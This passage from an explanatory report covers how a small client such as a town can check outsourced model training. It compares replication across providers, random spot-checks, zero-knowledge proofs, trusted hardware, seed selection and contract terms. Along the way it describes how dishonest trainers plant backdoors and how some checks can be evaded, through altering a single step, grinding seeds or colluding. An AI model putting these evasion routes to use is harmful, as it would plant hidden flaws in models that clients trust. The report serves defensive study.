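One provider, the primary, does the whole job. The client splits the job into sub-runs of k steps and downloads the weights after each. For a few sub-runs, it also sends the same starting weights and instructions to the other providers, then measures the distance between every pair of returned models. Models from honest providers differ only by chance, so they should lie close together. A provider that also trains a backdoor is teaching its model a second task, which should move that model away from the rest.

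Jia and colleagues found that a dishonest provider can keep its weights close to the honest ones and still change what the model does. Comparing the weights directly would be simplest, but they recommend comparing behaviour with a distance called Zest. Zest randomly masks parts of some reference pictures and records how the model's answers change. This shows which parts of each picture matter to the model, and two models are close if the same parts matter to both.

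The client doesn't know which providers are honest, but it assumes that at least h of them are. Since h honest providers form h(h − 1)/2 pairs, the client looks for the group of that many pairwise distances with the least variation. It then takes the h − 1 of the primary provider's distances that best fit this group and tests statistically whether they could come from the same distribution. If they almost certainly don't, the client suspects the primary provider.

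Jia and colleagues simulated eight honest and eight malicious providers, with each malicious provider using a different backdoor method or trigger. The tests used three standard picture collections: CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs). Across 15 runs with varying settings, 239 of the method's 240 judgements were correct (99.6%). The one mistake was a false alarm about an honest provider early in training, so the method caught all 120 malicious cases. But these cases were variants of the same eight attacks, so they are weaker evidence than 120 unrelated attacks would have been.

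The researchers also tested the method against attackers who knew exactly how it worked, including which reference pictures the client would use. These attackers trained their backdoored models to imitate a clean one, but the models didn't come close enough to pass. By contrast, a dishonest trainer could get about half of its backdoored models past Neural Cleanse, which examines only the finished model.

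RTTD tests one sub-run at a time, so it correctly cleared honest providers who continued training from a model that already had a backdoor. For the same reason, it misses a backdoor planted in a sub-run the client didn't replicate. Zest works only for classifiers, so it suits the town but not a client with a chatbot.

### What replication costs and how much it catches

In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, a run has 45 sub-runs of 2,000 steps, or 90,000 steps in total. Suppose the client replicates five sub-runs (m = 5) on three providers, counting the primary one (n = 3). The extra work is

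m × k × (n − 1) = 5 × 2,000 × 2 = 20,000 steps

which adds about 22% to the computing. If the primary provider tampers with only one step, the chance that this step falls in a replicated sub-run is

m × k / T = 10,000 / 90,000 ≈ 11%

where T is the total number of steps. This is the worst case. If the provider tampered with ten of the 45 sub-runs, the client would replicate at least one of them about 73% of the time. Jia and colleagues add that models tend to forget a backdoor planted early unless the trainer keeps reinforcing it, and they confirmed this in one of their image classifiers.

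The 22% figure is too optimistic because three providers aren't enough for the statistical test. Jia and colleagues found that the test needs about six honest providers to be right more than 95% of the time. With eight providers, six of them honest, the extra computing rises to 78%. A client with access to only three could give each of them the same job five times. That worked in the one case Jia and colleagues describe, with one malicious provider out of three, but the extra cost would be 156%, which is still only about $310 for the town. The time spent setting up accounts with several companies and sending them the data would probably cost more.

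The method also assumes that the providers don't collude and that no two of them plant the same backdoor. Malicious providers who share a backdoor return similar models, which can form a tight group. If there are as many of them as honest providers, the client may mistake their group for the honest one. This could happen without collusion, for example if an intruder tampered with a software library that several providers use.

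### Random spot-checks

A client with a single trainer needs a record that the trainer can't change afterwards. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), one scientist trains a model and another verifies it. The trainer first publishes a full specification, then divides the run into segments of 50 steps and saves what the verifier would need to repeat each one. The trainer also publishes a hash of these files, so it can't change them later without the verifier noticing. After the hash is published, a random draw decides which segments the verifier repeats.

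The verifier starts from a segment's first checkpoint w, repeats the 50 steps to get ŵ, and compares this with the trainer's final weights w′:

error = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

The error is close to 0 for honest work. It is exactly 1 if the trainer did nothing and submitted the same weights as both the start and the end of the segment.

Suppose the trainer made up a share s of the segments and the verifier checks k of them. (This k is the number of checks, not the length of a sub-run.) Each check picks an honest segment with a probability of at most 1 − s, so the chance of catching the trainer is at least

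1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If 10% of the segments are made up, 22 checks catch the trainer about 90% of the time, since 0.9²² ≈ 0.10. The number of checks needed for 90% detection rises quickly as the share falls:

| Share of segments made up | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 30% | 7 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 1% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 |

Nguyen and colleagues made ten checks per run, and the results roughly followed the formula. When 10% of a run was fabricated, between 31% and 49% of the runs passed, compared with the formula's maximum of 35%. The 49% was mostly due to unlucky draws. At 30% fabrication, 2% to 4% passed, and at 50% none did.

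Spot-checks are therefore a good defence against a trainer who wants to save on computing. Skipping a tenth of the town's run would save only $20, so a trainer who cheats for money has to skip a large part of it, and a few checks will probably catch that.

Spot checks are a poor defence against the paving company's accomplice, who may need to change very little. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin wrote backdoors directly into the weights of finished models, and such a change would fit into one segment of the training run. In Nguyen and colleagues' runs, ten checks would find a single altered segment only 1.5% to 12% of the time. Xia and colleagues calculate similar odds for a run of 200 steps, where ten checks have a 5% chance of finding an error if one step is wrong, 23% if five are, and 41% if ten are.

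Xia and colleagues tried to improve on these odds by checking suspicious steps more often. The trainer reports the loss and the size of the update at every step, and the verifier mostly checks steps with unusual values. Compared with purely random checks that had the same chance of picking at least one bad step, this cut audit time by 49% or 67% when the trainer had used the wrong learning rate. Audits took 38% longer when the trainer had skipped updates, which left less of a trace in the reports. Purely random checks may be the safer choice, because a client doesn't know in advance which kind of cheating to expect, and a careful cheat could report unremarkable numbers.

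The verifier also has to close two loopholes in *SciCheck* that Nguyen and colleagues point out. If the trainer learns the draws one by one during training, it can safely fabricate everything after the last one, so it should commit to the whole run before the first draw. The trainer could also submit honest segments from one run and deliver the model from another, so the verifier should check that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends with the delivered weights. These comparisons take hardly any computation.

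Verification with *SciCheck* took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier trains a complete reference model. The verifier uses this model partly to see what normal training statistics look like, but the statistical check added little because fabricated runs that copied genuine statistics looked almost the same as honest ones. Nearly all the useful evidence came from repeating segments, which took less than 1.5 seconds per run. The reference model also helps to set the tolerance, so a client couldn't just leave it out, though a shorter reference run might be enough.

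The networks had only 100,000 to 500,000 weights, whereas the town's has about 20 million. The image classifier's results are a particular concern, because its calculations didn't repeat exactly on a graphics processor. Its tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, and at the upper end a segment could pass even if its end point was wrong by most of the distance the weights had moved. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test forgers who adapt to the check.

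### Stricter comparisons at a lower cost

*OVIG* addresses the tolerance problem for clients who outsource the further training of an existing model. A committee repeats randomly chosen intervals of the training. It then calculates how its own final weights and the trainer's would each change in response to the same batch of examples, and compares these gradients, rather than the weights themselves, number by number. Because a single overall distance can hide a large change in a few places, the committee sorts the differences by size and checks them against limits at many points from smallest to largest. The limits come from honest runs on ten types of graphics processor, so the committee doesn't need the same chip as the trainer.

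*OVIG* compares methods by trying to change a model's answers on 100 chosen examples that it barely got right, while keeping each change small enough to pass the check. The attack never succeeded under *OVIG*'s own check. Under a proof-of-learning check on a language model, it failed when the verifier compared weights after every step, but succeeded on 31 examples when the comparisons were 400 steps apart and on all 100 when they were 2,000 steps apart. Under the same check on an image classifier, it succeeded 60% of the time even with a comparison after every step.

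RTTD also did badly in this comparison, with the attacker succeeding 64% of the time. But *OVIG* tested competing methods in simplified form, and it applied RTTD to a language model that generates text, although Zest is meant for classifiers. The attack also changed a few borderline answers rather than planting a trigger. The result is a reason for caution about RTTD, but it doesn't invalidate the 99.6% figure.

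Checking 5% of the intervals with a committee of five added 14.3% to the computing, not counting the work of setting the limits. The odds are the same as in other spot-checks, so tampering in one interval has a 95% chance of escaping. *OVIG* relies on money to make up for this. The trainer pays a deposit and loses it if any checked interval fails. Let p be the chance of detection, f the chance of wrongly rejecting honest work, R the trainer's fee, L the penalty and V what a successful backdoor is worth to the trainer. If the trainer saves no computing by cheating, honesty pays better when

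(p − f)(R + L) > (1 − p)V

Suppose the town pays $16,400 in all, and the paving company offers $50,000 for a backdoor that fits into one interval. With p = 5% and f = 0.5%, the penalty L would have to exceed about $1.04 million, which is more than any small training company would deposit. The deposits in the paper's examples are a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, which may deter a trainer from skipping work but not from accepting a large bribe.

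In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) move most of the checking to the trainer's own machine. A program there records a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update. It also repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, and writes everything into a signed certificate. For a language model with 2 billion weights, this took up to 1.19 times the running time and 1.11 times the memory of ordinary training.

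If each altered update has a 1% chance of being rerun, a trainer who alters 300 of them gets caught about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), but one who alters a single update has only a 1% chance of getting caught. The certificate can also show whether the trainer used a particular example or undeclared data. The town could use this to check that the trainer used the town's photographs and nothing else.

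The checking program is hard to trust because it runs on a computer that the trainer controls. In the practical version, Liu and Sharma scramble part of the program and assume that the trainer can't imitate, extract or modify it. A skilled trainer with enough at stake might prove this engineering assumption wrong. Their mathematical guarantee applies to a version that uses zero-knowledge proofs instead.

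### Who could do the checking

A client that outsources because it has no computers or experts can't easily repeat even 50 steps, so each method needs somebody else to help:

| Method | Who checks | Who sees the client's data besides the trainer |
|---|---|---|
| RTTD | The client, with the help of other providers | Every provider |
| *SciCheck* | A second scientist who can train models | That scientist |
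| *ReplayAudit* | The client or someone it appoints | The auditor, for the steps it repeats |
| *OVIG* | A paid committee with an honest majority | The committee, and possibly the public |
| *Training Witnesses* | Anyone with the certificate, such as a public website | Nobody, as the certificate contains only hashes |

The extra copies hardly matter for road photographs, but for the residents' records they create the risk that the town wants to avoid, and *OVIG* offers no privacy during audits. *Training Witnesses* requires the least work from the client. Liu and Sharma verified certificates on a single processor core, and they have set up a website that verifies them automatically. However, the site is meant to make research results more trustworthy, and they tested the system only on language models.

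The town could more realistically ask a university group or a second training company to be the verifier. Repeating 5% of a 20-hour run would take an hour and cost about $10, so the town would mainly pay for a few days of the verifier's time. The verifier should have no ties to the trainer, because Xia and colleagues' system, like the others, offers no protection if the two collude.

Because the job is so small, the town could also avoid the poor odds of spot-checks by having all of it repeated. If the specification fixes the chip, the software, the starting weights and every random choice, a second company could repeat the final training run for about $200. An exact match would rule out even one altered step, unless the two companies had colluded. Xia and colleagues have shown that exact repetition works for fine-tuning language models. But the town's network is an image classifier, the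 kind that didn't repeat exactly in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, so the town should have both companies test the exact settings on a short stretch of training before relying on those settings.

Even an exact match proves only that the trainer followed the specification. If the road crew sprayed white circles around the potholes, or a stranger had planted a backdoor in the pretrained model, the second run would reproduce the problem. The second company would also need the trainer's program, which the trainer may refuse to share if it regards its method as a trade secret.

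## Can cryptography or secure hardware prove that training was done correctly?

Cryptography and secure hardware could let the town check the training without having a second company repeat it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the trainer supplies mathematical evidence that it carried out every update as specified. With a trusted execution environment, the training program runs in a protected area of a processor, and the processor signs a statement identifying the program.

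### From photographs to equations

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets a party show that it correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset, while revealing nothing else about either (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, 2024).

A commitment is a short fingerprint of some data. The trainer can't change the data afterwards without changing the fingerprint. For a dataset, the commitment is often the top hash of a Merkle tree. To build the tree, a program hashes every photograph, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. The town can calculate the same hash from its own copy of the 19,000 photographs and compare the two. The trainer can also prove that one photograph belongs to the set by supplying 15 hashes, because 15 rounds of pairing are enough for 32,768 photographs.

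After committing to the data, starting weights and settings, the trainer writes each update as a set of equations. For a weight w, a learning rate η and a gradient g (how fast the loss changes as w changes), one of them is

w_new = w_old − ηg

Other equations tie g to the photographs through every layer of the network. A valid proof shows that the trainer knows values that satisfy all the equations at once.

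Each update has to start from the weights that the previous one produced, and the trainer can combine the proofs of all the updates into one. In Abbaszadeh and colleagues' system, Kaizen, the final proof is 1.36 megabytes and the client can check it in about a tenth of a second, regardless of the number of updates. The client also has to check that the file it received matches the fingerprint of the final weights, because the trainer could otherwise prove an honest run and deliver a different model.

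A zero-knowledge proof hides the town's data and the model's weights from whoever checks the proof, but the trainer sees the data because training requires it. A trainer could sell the residents' records and still prove that every update was correct.

### Checking a long sum with a few questions

The proof can be short because a client can check a long sum without adding it up. This matters because neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, and each entry in a matrix product is a sum. The standard method, the sumcheck protocol, works even on a sum of four numbers. Let

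f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y + xy

and suppose the trainer claims that the values of f for x and y equal to 0 or 1 add up to 11. (They are 1, 2, 3 and 5.) The trainer adds up the two values of y but leaves x open, and sends the client the result:

p(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = 3 + 5x

The client checks that p(0) + p(1) = 3 + 8 = 11. It then picks a random number for x, say 4, and calculates p(4) = 23. The trainer must show that f(4, 0) + f(4, 1) = 23, so it sends q(y) = f(4, y) = 9 + 5y, and the client checks that q(0) + q(1) = 9 + 14 = 23. Finally, the client picks a random y, say 7, and checks that f(4, 7) equals q(7) = 44. The trainer proves the value of f(4, 7) from its commitment.

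If the trainer claims 12 instead, it has to send a false p. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false p almost certainly has the wrong value at the client's random x. The trainer must then defend another false claim in the next round. Real systems choose x from about 2²⁵⁴ possible numbers, so the chance that a false p has the right value there is negligible. A sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. In practice, the trainer derives the "random" choices by hashing everything it has sent so far, so the client needn't stay online.

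Functions such as φ, which replaces negative numbers with zero, are harder to express as sums and products. The usual solution is a public table of every allowed input and its output, with a proof that each pair the trainer used is in the table. For exponentials the table would be enormous, so *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits each input into five parts, looks up each part in a table of 65,536 entries, and multiplies the results.

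Rounding is another difficulty. Proof systems calculate with whole numbers, so a weight of 0.3 might be multiplied by 16,384 and stored as 4,915. The product of two such numbers is 16,384 times too large, so the trainer has to divide it by 16,384, round the result, and prove that the rounding was correct.

### Proving times for a small job

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain why proving that training was done correctly is slow. AI chips are built for short, imprecise numbers, whereas many proofs use numbers of about 256 bits. The trainer also has to account for every intermediate value. For one low-rank update of a language model with 7 billion weights, these calculations allocate about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. They fit on one graphics processor only because it handles the layers one at a time.

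Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) note that existing methods prove the whole training process, starting from the data and a random seed, so the trainer's work grows in proportion to the number of updates.

Published times for one update vary widely. The earliest system in the table is *zkDL* (2023). The newest fine-tuning figures come from Liao and colleagues and from Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*.

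| System | Model | Weights | Time to prove one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | 8-layer network | 10 million | Under 1 second |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Image classifier (VGG-11) | 10 million | 22 minutes |
| Liao and colleagues | Language models, low-rank adaptation | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes, plus 3 to 9 for commitments |
| Akgül and colleagues | Language model, low-rank adaptation | Not stated | 17 to 31 seconds |

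The number of weights is a poor guide to how much work a proof takes, which differs by a factor of more than 1,000 between two networks with 10 million weights each. VGG-11 is a convolutional network, which applies each weight at many positions in a picture and so does far more arithmetic per weight. The town's classifier would probably be convolutional too.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure for Abbaszadeh and colleagues' system, 882 seconds per update. Even at that speed, ten passes over 19,000 photographs in batches of 16 would require 11,880 updates, which would take about 121 days to prove. On a machine that costs $10 an hour, the proof would cost about $29,000, for a training run that cost $200. The town's network is also twice as large. If the trainer adjusted only the last layer, the proof would be much easier, but the town could then repeat the work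 on an office computer.

Proving a very small language-model job is closer to affordable. Suppose the town wants a model to draft replies to residents, and the trainer fine-tunes it with one pass over 1,000 old letters, one letter per update. At Liao and colleagues' speeds, the proofs and commitments would take 77 hours for the smallest model and 223 for the slowest, and cost roughly $770 to $2,230. Three passes over 19,000 letters would take at least six months.

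Checking may also take longer than reported. Liao and colleagues reported less than four seconds, but when Xia and colleagues measured the same system, checking took 14% to 31% of the proving time, which means tens of seconds or more per update. This is still manageable for 1,000 updates, but a client would want the proofs folded into one.

Akgül and colleagues' system does fold them. The final proof for a whole run is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop checks it in less than 0.2 seconds. The trainer also commits to the source and licence of every example, and can prove that it stayed within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of medical texts. When the researchers secretly changed the learning rate, the proof failed. But the proving times are hard to judge without knowing the size of the model, and the whole-number arithmetic raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text,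 by 2% to 3%. The equations also allow a small error in each step, which a dishonest trainer might exploit, as forgers did with proof-of-learning.

### Proving the score instead

A trainer can save nearly all of this cost by proving something about the finished model only. In Liang and colleagues' method, the trainer commits to the weights, the client then reveals its test examples, and the trainer proves what the committed model scores on them. For language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights this takes 41 to 59 seconds, and for one with 13 billion about 131 seconds, regardless of how long the training took. (The researchers timed the separate operations and added them up, so a complete proof may take longer.)

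This amounts to a held-out test that the trainer can't cheat on by swapping models. It could help a client that never receives the weights, but the trainer sees the test examples, so the client needs new ones next time. The town can run its own test, though a model with a backdoor would pass either one.

### Training in a protected area

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes trusted execution environments as isolated modules within a chip. The isolation keeps other software on the machine, including the operating system, from reading or changing what happens inside.

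To use a secure processor, the town would first agree on a training program with the trainer and calculate the program's hash. The processor loads the program into protected memory, hashes it, and signs the hash with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This signed statement is called an attestation. The town checks the signature, compares the hash with its own, and only then sends its data through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected memory.

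The attestation identifies the program but not the data, so the program has to hash the photographs, settings and finished weights and include those hashes in a signed result. Somebody also has to read the program, because secure hardware would correctly run even Song and colleagues' training program, which hides private data in the weights.

If the program is sound, this method can keep the residents' records from the trainer, which a zero-knowledge proof can't do.

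Main processors with such protection are widely available. Some recent graphics processors have it too, but *Trusting What You Cannot See* cautions that support on graphics processors and other AI chips is still inconsistent. Before using a graphics processor, the protected program must verify that processor's own attestation, and the data must stay encrypted between the two chips.

The same paper measured how much the older approach, running all the training in a protected area of a main processor, slows training. ViT-Large, an image classifier, needed 6.8 seconds for 2,048 examples on ordinary hardware and 210.7 seconds in the protected area, 31 times as long. At that rate, the town's 20-hour run would take almost 26 days. Most of the slowdown probably came from not using a graphics processor, since the paper estimates that protection alone makes a main processor only 1.5 to 2 times slower.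 A protected graphics processor should therefore be much faster on a job that fits on one chip.

Protecting only a small part of the work slows training even less. Akgül and colleagues used a protected area only for the program that selects examples and fixes the settings, which added 3% to 6% to the running time. They left the heavy arithmetic outside and checked it with the zero-knowledge proof.

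### Attacks on the hardware, and whom to trust

Attackers may be able to defeat the protection. *Trusting What You Cannot See* acknowledges such attacks but leaves them outside its scope, and warns that its guarantees fail if somebody compromises the protected area. For example, an attacker who obtained the chip's secret key could sign a statement about a protected program that never ran.

This is a serious weakness for outsourced training, because a trainer who owns the server can open it and tamper with the hardware. The town would be safer if the trainer rented protected machines from a large cloud company with no stake in road repairs. The town would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, the cloud company's staff and whoever reviewed the program.

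A zero-knowledge proof lets the client check the training without trusting the trainer's hardware. The client still has to trust the cryptographic assumptions and the software that turns training into equations. If that software leaves out an equation, a false update could pass the check, and a small organisation has no way of spotting the omission. Some proof systems also need public parameters that somebody generated honestly beforehand.

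### Auditing a provider that keeps the weights

*Trusting What You Cannot See* proposes a compromise for clients who fine-tune a provider's private model. The provider trains on ordinary graphics processors and uses protected hardware only for spot-checks afterwards.

The method divides training into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers for a few steps. The provider stores the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the client. After training, the client picks some blocks, and a protected area on the provider's side recalculates them and reports whether the results match. The client never sees the weights, and each block is small enough to fit in the protected memory. The numbers leaving one block must match those entering the next, which links the checks on separate blocks.

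For a language model with 14 billion weights, this made training 11% to 28% slower and took 179 to 304 gigabytes of storage per 2,048 examples. Larger blocks added less overhead for the provider, but each took longer to check, up to about two minutes. For ViT-Large, training was 26% to 71% slower.

The chance of catching a dishonest provider depends on how much it changed. If it skipped half the steps when fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights, checking 5% of the blocks would catch it 99.3% of the time, according to the paper's calculations. If it poisoned a tenth of the examples, checking 20% of the blocks at random would catch it only 36% of the time. Half as many checks would catch it 98% of the time if they were all on the blocks where the data enter the network. But a provider that altered a tenth of the weights in a single step would escape half the time even if the client checked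 half of the blocks. The client can rule this out by checking every block, but that takes much more computation.

The client can also use the method to check individual answers after training, which would expose a provider that switched to a cheaper model after the client accepted the original. These checks need 32-bit numbers because, with the 16-bit format common in AI, ordinary rounding differences were about as large as some malicious changes.

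| Method | Extra computing | A single altered update | Hides data from the trainer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of every update | About 1,000 times the update itself, for large language models | Caught | No |
| Whole run in a protected main processor | 31 times as long, for ViT-Large | Prevented | Yes |
| Spot-checks in protected hardware | 11% to 83% in training, plus the checks | Caught only if the client picks an affected block | No |

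For the road classifier, paying a second company $200 to repeat the run is better value than any of these methods. Protected hardware makes more sense for the model trained on residents' records, because the town wouldn't want to send those records to two companies.

### Who chooses the random numbers

A trainer can plant a backdoor just by choosing the random numbers used in training, so a proof that it used a particular list of numbers gives little assurance if the trainer wrote the list.

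The specification should therefore name a public generator that expands one short number, the seed, into all the random numbers the run needs. The trainer then can't arrange the examples as it likes. But if the trainer chooses the seed, it can try many and keep the one whose model has the flaw most useful to it. For the town's model, 100 complete runs would cost about $20,000, though a trainer might be able to reject most seeds early.

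The simplest remedy is for the town to choose the seed by rolling dice after the trainer has committed to the data, program and settings. A trainer that knew the seed earlier could adapt those choices to it.

The trainer may not want to let the town choose the seed alone, especially if the trainer's fee depends on the result, so they can choose it jointly. The trainer picks 417, adds random padding so that nobody can guess the number from its hash, and sends the hash. The town answers with 802. The trainer reveals 417 and the padding, the town checks the hash, and they use the last three digits of the sum, 219, as the seed. The seed is random as long as either of them chose at random. Real seeds would have far more digits.

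The trainer learns the result first and could refuse to reveal its number, or later claim that the computer crashed and ask for a new seed. Each new seed gives it another try, so the town should keep the old seed after a crash and treat a refusal as a failure to deliver.

Akgül and colleagues' system has a public mode and a private mode. In the public mode, the client can use a shared seed to recalculate which examples belong in each batch. The private mode hides both the seed and the selection. The proof shows that every example came from the committed dataset, but a trainer who picks the hidden seed could apparently try several before choosing one.

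### A correct run of the wrong procedure

Allen and colleagues distinguish between what a user wants, the program meant to achieve it, the program's input, and its output. A proof or an attestation can show that the output came from that program and that input, but not that the program does what the user wanted or that the input is true.

Like an exact rerun, a valid proof therefore doesn't rule out misleading photographs or a backdoored pretrained model. Even the accuracy of the source and licence records depends on whoever entered them, because a commitment prevents later changes to a label but doesn't show that the label was true.

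These methods help least when the town hires a vendor for its expertise. Because the vendor writes the procedure, it can include a step that adds 500 images of potholes with blue crosses and labels them as lengthwise cracks, then prove that it carried out that step. The town could forbid added examples, but vendors often have good reasons to add some. It could also ask an independent specialist to review the procedure before training starts. The proof would then show that the vendor followed the reviewed procedure, but the specialist would still have to notice the blue crosses during the review.

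## What can contracts, purchasing rules and shared services do?

If the town pays a fixed fee regardless of the model's score, the trainer profits most by doing as little work as possible. *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies how a client should pay a trainer whose work it can't watch.

In their model, the trainer privately decides how many labelled examples to use and bears the cost. The client sees only j, the number of its m test examples that the finished model gets right, so it can't tell whether a low score is due to bad luck or too little work. Before the work starts, the client announces a payment t(j) for every possible score. The trainer then chooses the amount of work that maximises its expected payment after costs.

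### A worked example

Suppose the town wants the trainer to check the labels on all 19,000 of its photographs and train on all of them, which costs the trainer $8,500 and gives a true accuracy of 95%. The trainer could instead use 2,000 of the photographs without checking their labels, which costs it $500 and gives 93%.

Let f₁(j) be the chance of j correct answers after the cheap job and f₂(j) the chance after the careful one. Saig and colleagues prove that the contract with the lowest maximum payment is all-or-nothing. The client pays an amount B for every score that is at least as likely after careful work as after cheap work, and nothing for any other score. With costs c₁ and c₂,

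B = (c₂ − c₁) / TV

TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of |f₂(j) − f₁(j)| over all scores j. It is 0 if the two jobs produce each score equally often, and 1 if they have no scores in common.

On 1,000 photographs, every score from 941 up is likelier after the careful job. The careful job reaches 941 about 91.3% of the time and the cheap one 9.4%. TV is the difference, 0.819, so

B = 8,000 / 0.819 ≈ $9,770

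At that price the trainer expects a profit of about $420 from either job, so a slightly higher payment makes the careful job the better choice. The town has to offer more than the extra $8,000 that careful work costs, because careful work sometimes fails the test and cheap work sometimes passes it.

A small test set makes careful work more likely to fail by chance and cheap work more likely to pass. With only 100 photographs, the best threshold is 95. The careful job reaches it 61.6% of the time and the cheap one 29.1%, and B rises to about $24,600. The town's expected payment for careful work rises from roughly $8,900 to $15,200. Labelling the other 900 photographs would take five hours and save the town about $6,200.

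Paying in proportion to the score works badly here because two extra points of accuracy would raise the payment by only 2% of the maximum. The maximum would have to be $400,000 to cover $8,000 of extra work.

### When a threshold is the right contract

If the trainer has two options, paying only when the score reaches a threshold is optimal as long as a higher score is always stronger evidence of the careful job. With more than two options, the work must also have diminishing returns, so that each extra dollar adds less than the last to the chance of reaching the threshold. Without such conditions, finding the cheapest all-or-nothing contract is NP-hard. Saig and colleagues tested their method on recorded learning curves, which show how accuracy grows with the amount of data. The best contract used a threshold in more than 85% of cases, and restricting the client to simple contracts generally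 raised the budget by less than 1%.

The client has to know roughly what careful work would achieve. It can train small models on a pilot set, fit a curve such as a − b/nᶜ to their accuracies, where n is the dataset size, and extrapolate to larger datasets. In the experiments, guessing slightly too low did little harm, but guessing even slightly too high made the trainer choose the smallest dataset available. If the town demanded 965 correct answers, for example, careful work would reach that threshold less than 2% of the time, so the extra $8,000 would be wasted. A town that is unsure about its threshold should set it on the low side.

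Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues (2023) are more positive about proportional payment in *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning*, because they don't fix a budget. They measure the value of the model's accuracy to the client, minus what the client pays. Their benchmark is what the client could get if it knew the best achievable accuracy and test scores didn't vary by chance. They assume that error above the unavoidable minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/nᵖ, where n is the number of examples. A proportional contract then secures at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the benchmark, and about 70% if p is one half.

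This holds even if the client has only one test example, because good and bad luck cancel out on average and the trainer is assumed to care only about its average pay. A real training company might refuse to let its fee depend on a single example.

If examples are cheap for the trainer, the client also doesn't need to know the best achievable accuracy. It offers a fixed share, about 30% when p is one half, of what accuracy is worth to it. Under that rule, the town would offer the $400,000 only if a perfectly accurate model were worth about $1.35 million to it.

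### Why no bonus for accuracy deters a backdoor

A trainer's expected payment is the sum of f(j) × t(j) over all scores j, where f(j) is the probability of score j and t(j) is the payment for it. If a backdoor leaves accuracy unchanged, f is the same with and without it, so the expected payment is also the same, whatever t the client chooses. The total variation distance (TV) between the two score distributions is then 0, and no finite B is large enough to deter the trainer. The paving company only has to offer the trainer more than the backdoor costs to plant.

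A backdoor that slightly lowers accuracy is almost as hard to deter. If true accuracy fell from 95% to 94.9%, TV would be about 0.06, and the town would have to offer a bonus of well over $800,000 to outweigh a $50,000 bribe.

Payment terms can discourage tampering if they depend on something other than accuracy. Suppose the town accepts and pays for the model only if a second company repeats the run and gets exactly the same weights. A trainer that tampered with the run would lose its fee, and the paving company would get nothing for its bribe because the town would not use the model.

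### Terms to ask for

The town can also write specific duties into the contract:

| Term | Abuse it addresses | Could a small client enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| A record of all data and pretrained models, with hashes | Undeclared data, a cheaper or dubious starting model | Partly. It can check that the record is complete and matches its own files, but not that it is true |
| Checkpoints and logs | Skipped training, tampering during the run | It can insist on getting them, but needs a specialist to use them |
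| Delivery of weights, training program and settings | Dependence on the trainer, a later switch to a cheaper model | Yes, by holding back the last payment |
| No other use of the data, and deletion afterwards | Resale, training models for other clients | Hardly, unless a copy turns up somewhere |
| Audit rights | Skimped work, poor security, secret subcontracting | Only if it can pay an auditor |
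| Notice of incidents within a few days | Intruders, dishonest employees, leaks | Only if the trainer notices the incident and admits it |
| Liability for losses | Any abuse that comes to light | Only if it can prove the cause and the trainer can pay |

A small client has the most leverage before it makes the last payment. If a town holds back a fifth of a $16,400 contract until the files arrive in working order, the trainer must deliver them to collect the remaining $3,280, and the town doesn't need a lawyer to enforce the term. Terms about what the trainer does afterwards on its own machines are much weaker.

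An audit clause should require the trainer to keep the files needed for random spot-checks, and it should name the verifier. A general right to audit the training is of little use if the trainer has kept nothing to audit.

The town has to settle all this before signing. The city employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed said that cities often didn't renegotiate contracts, and after harm had surfaced, three regretted how they had negotiated one. A city struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract allowed five phone calls for support. Cities and vendors also negotiated liability, including whether the vendor would cover the city if somebody sued it for bias.

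Many purchases never reach that stage. When a purchase fell below a city's cost limit, employees accepted the vendor's terms of use unchanged. The town's road classifier might cost less than the limit in some cities, so whoever commissions it should ask for a negotiated contract anyway.

### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a client that outsources training may still bear the main legal duties. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "provider" to include a company or public authority that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name, including for its own use. A European town that commissions a model for its staff can therefore be the legal provider, even though an outside firm did all the training.

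The heaviest duties in the European Commission's *AI Act* apply only to high-risk systems. These include safety components of critical infrastructure such as transport, tools for sorting job applications, and some systems that control access to essential services, such as credit scoring. The bank's loan classifier and a model that decides which residents get help with their rent are probably both high-risk. The road classifier probably isn't, since it only sorts photographs for a repair crew. But the town should take legal advice if it wants the model to decide by itself which road defects are dangerous.

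The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist "unauthorised third parties". It's unclear how far this rule covers a dishonest trainer, who is authorised to run the training. The article also requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, against manipulation of the training data and of pretrained components, and this requirement isn't limited to unauthorised third parties.

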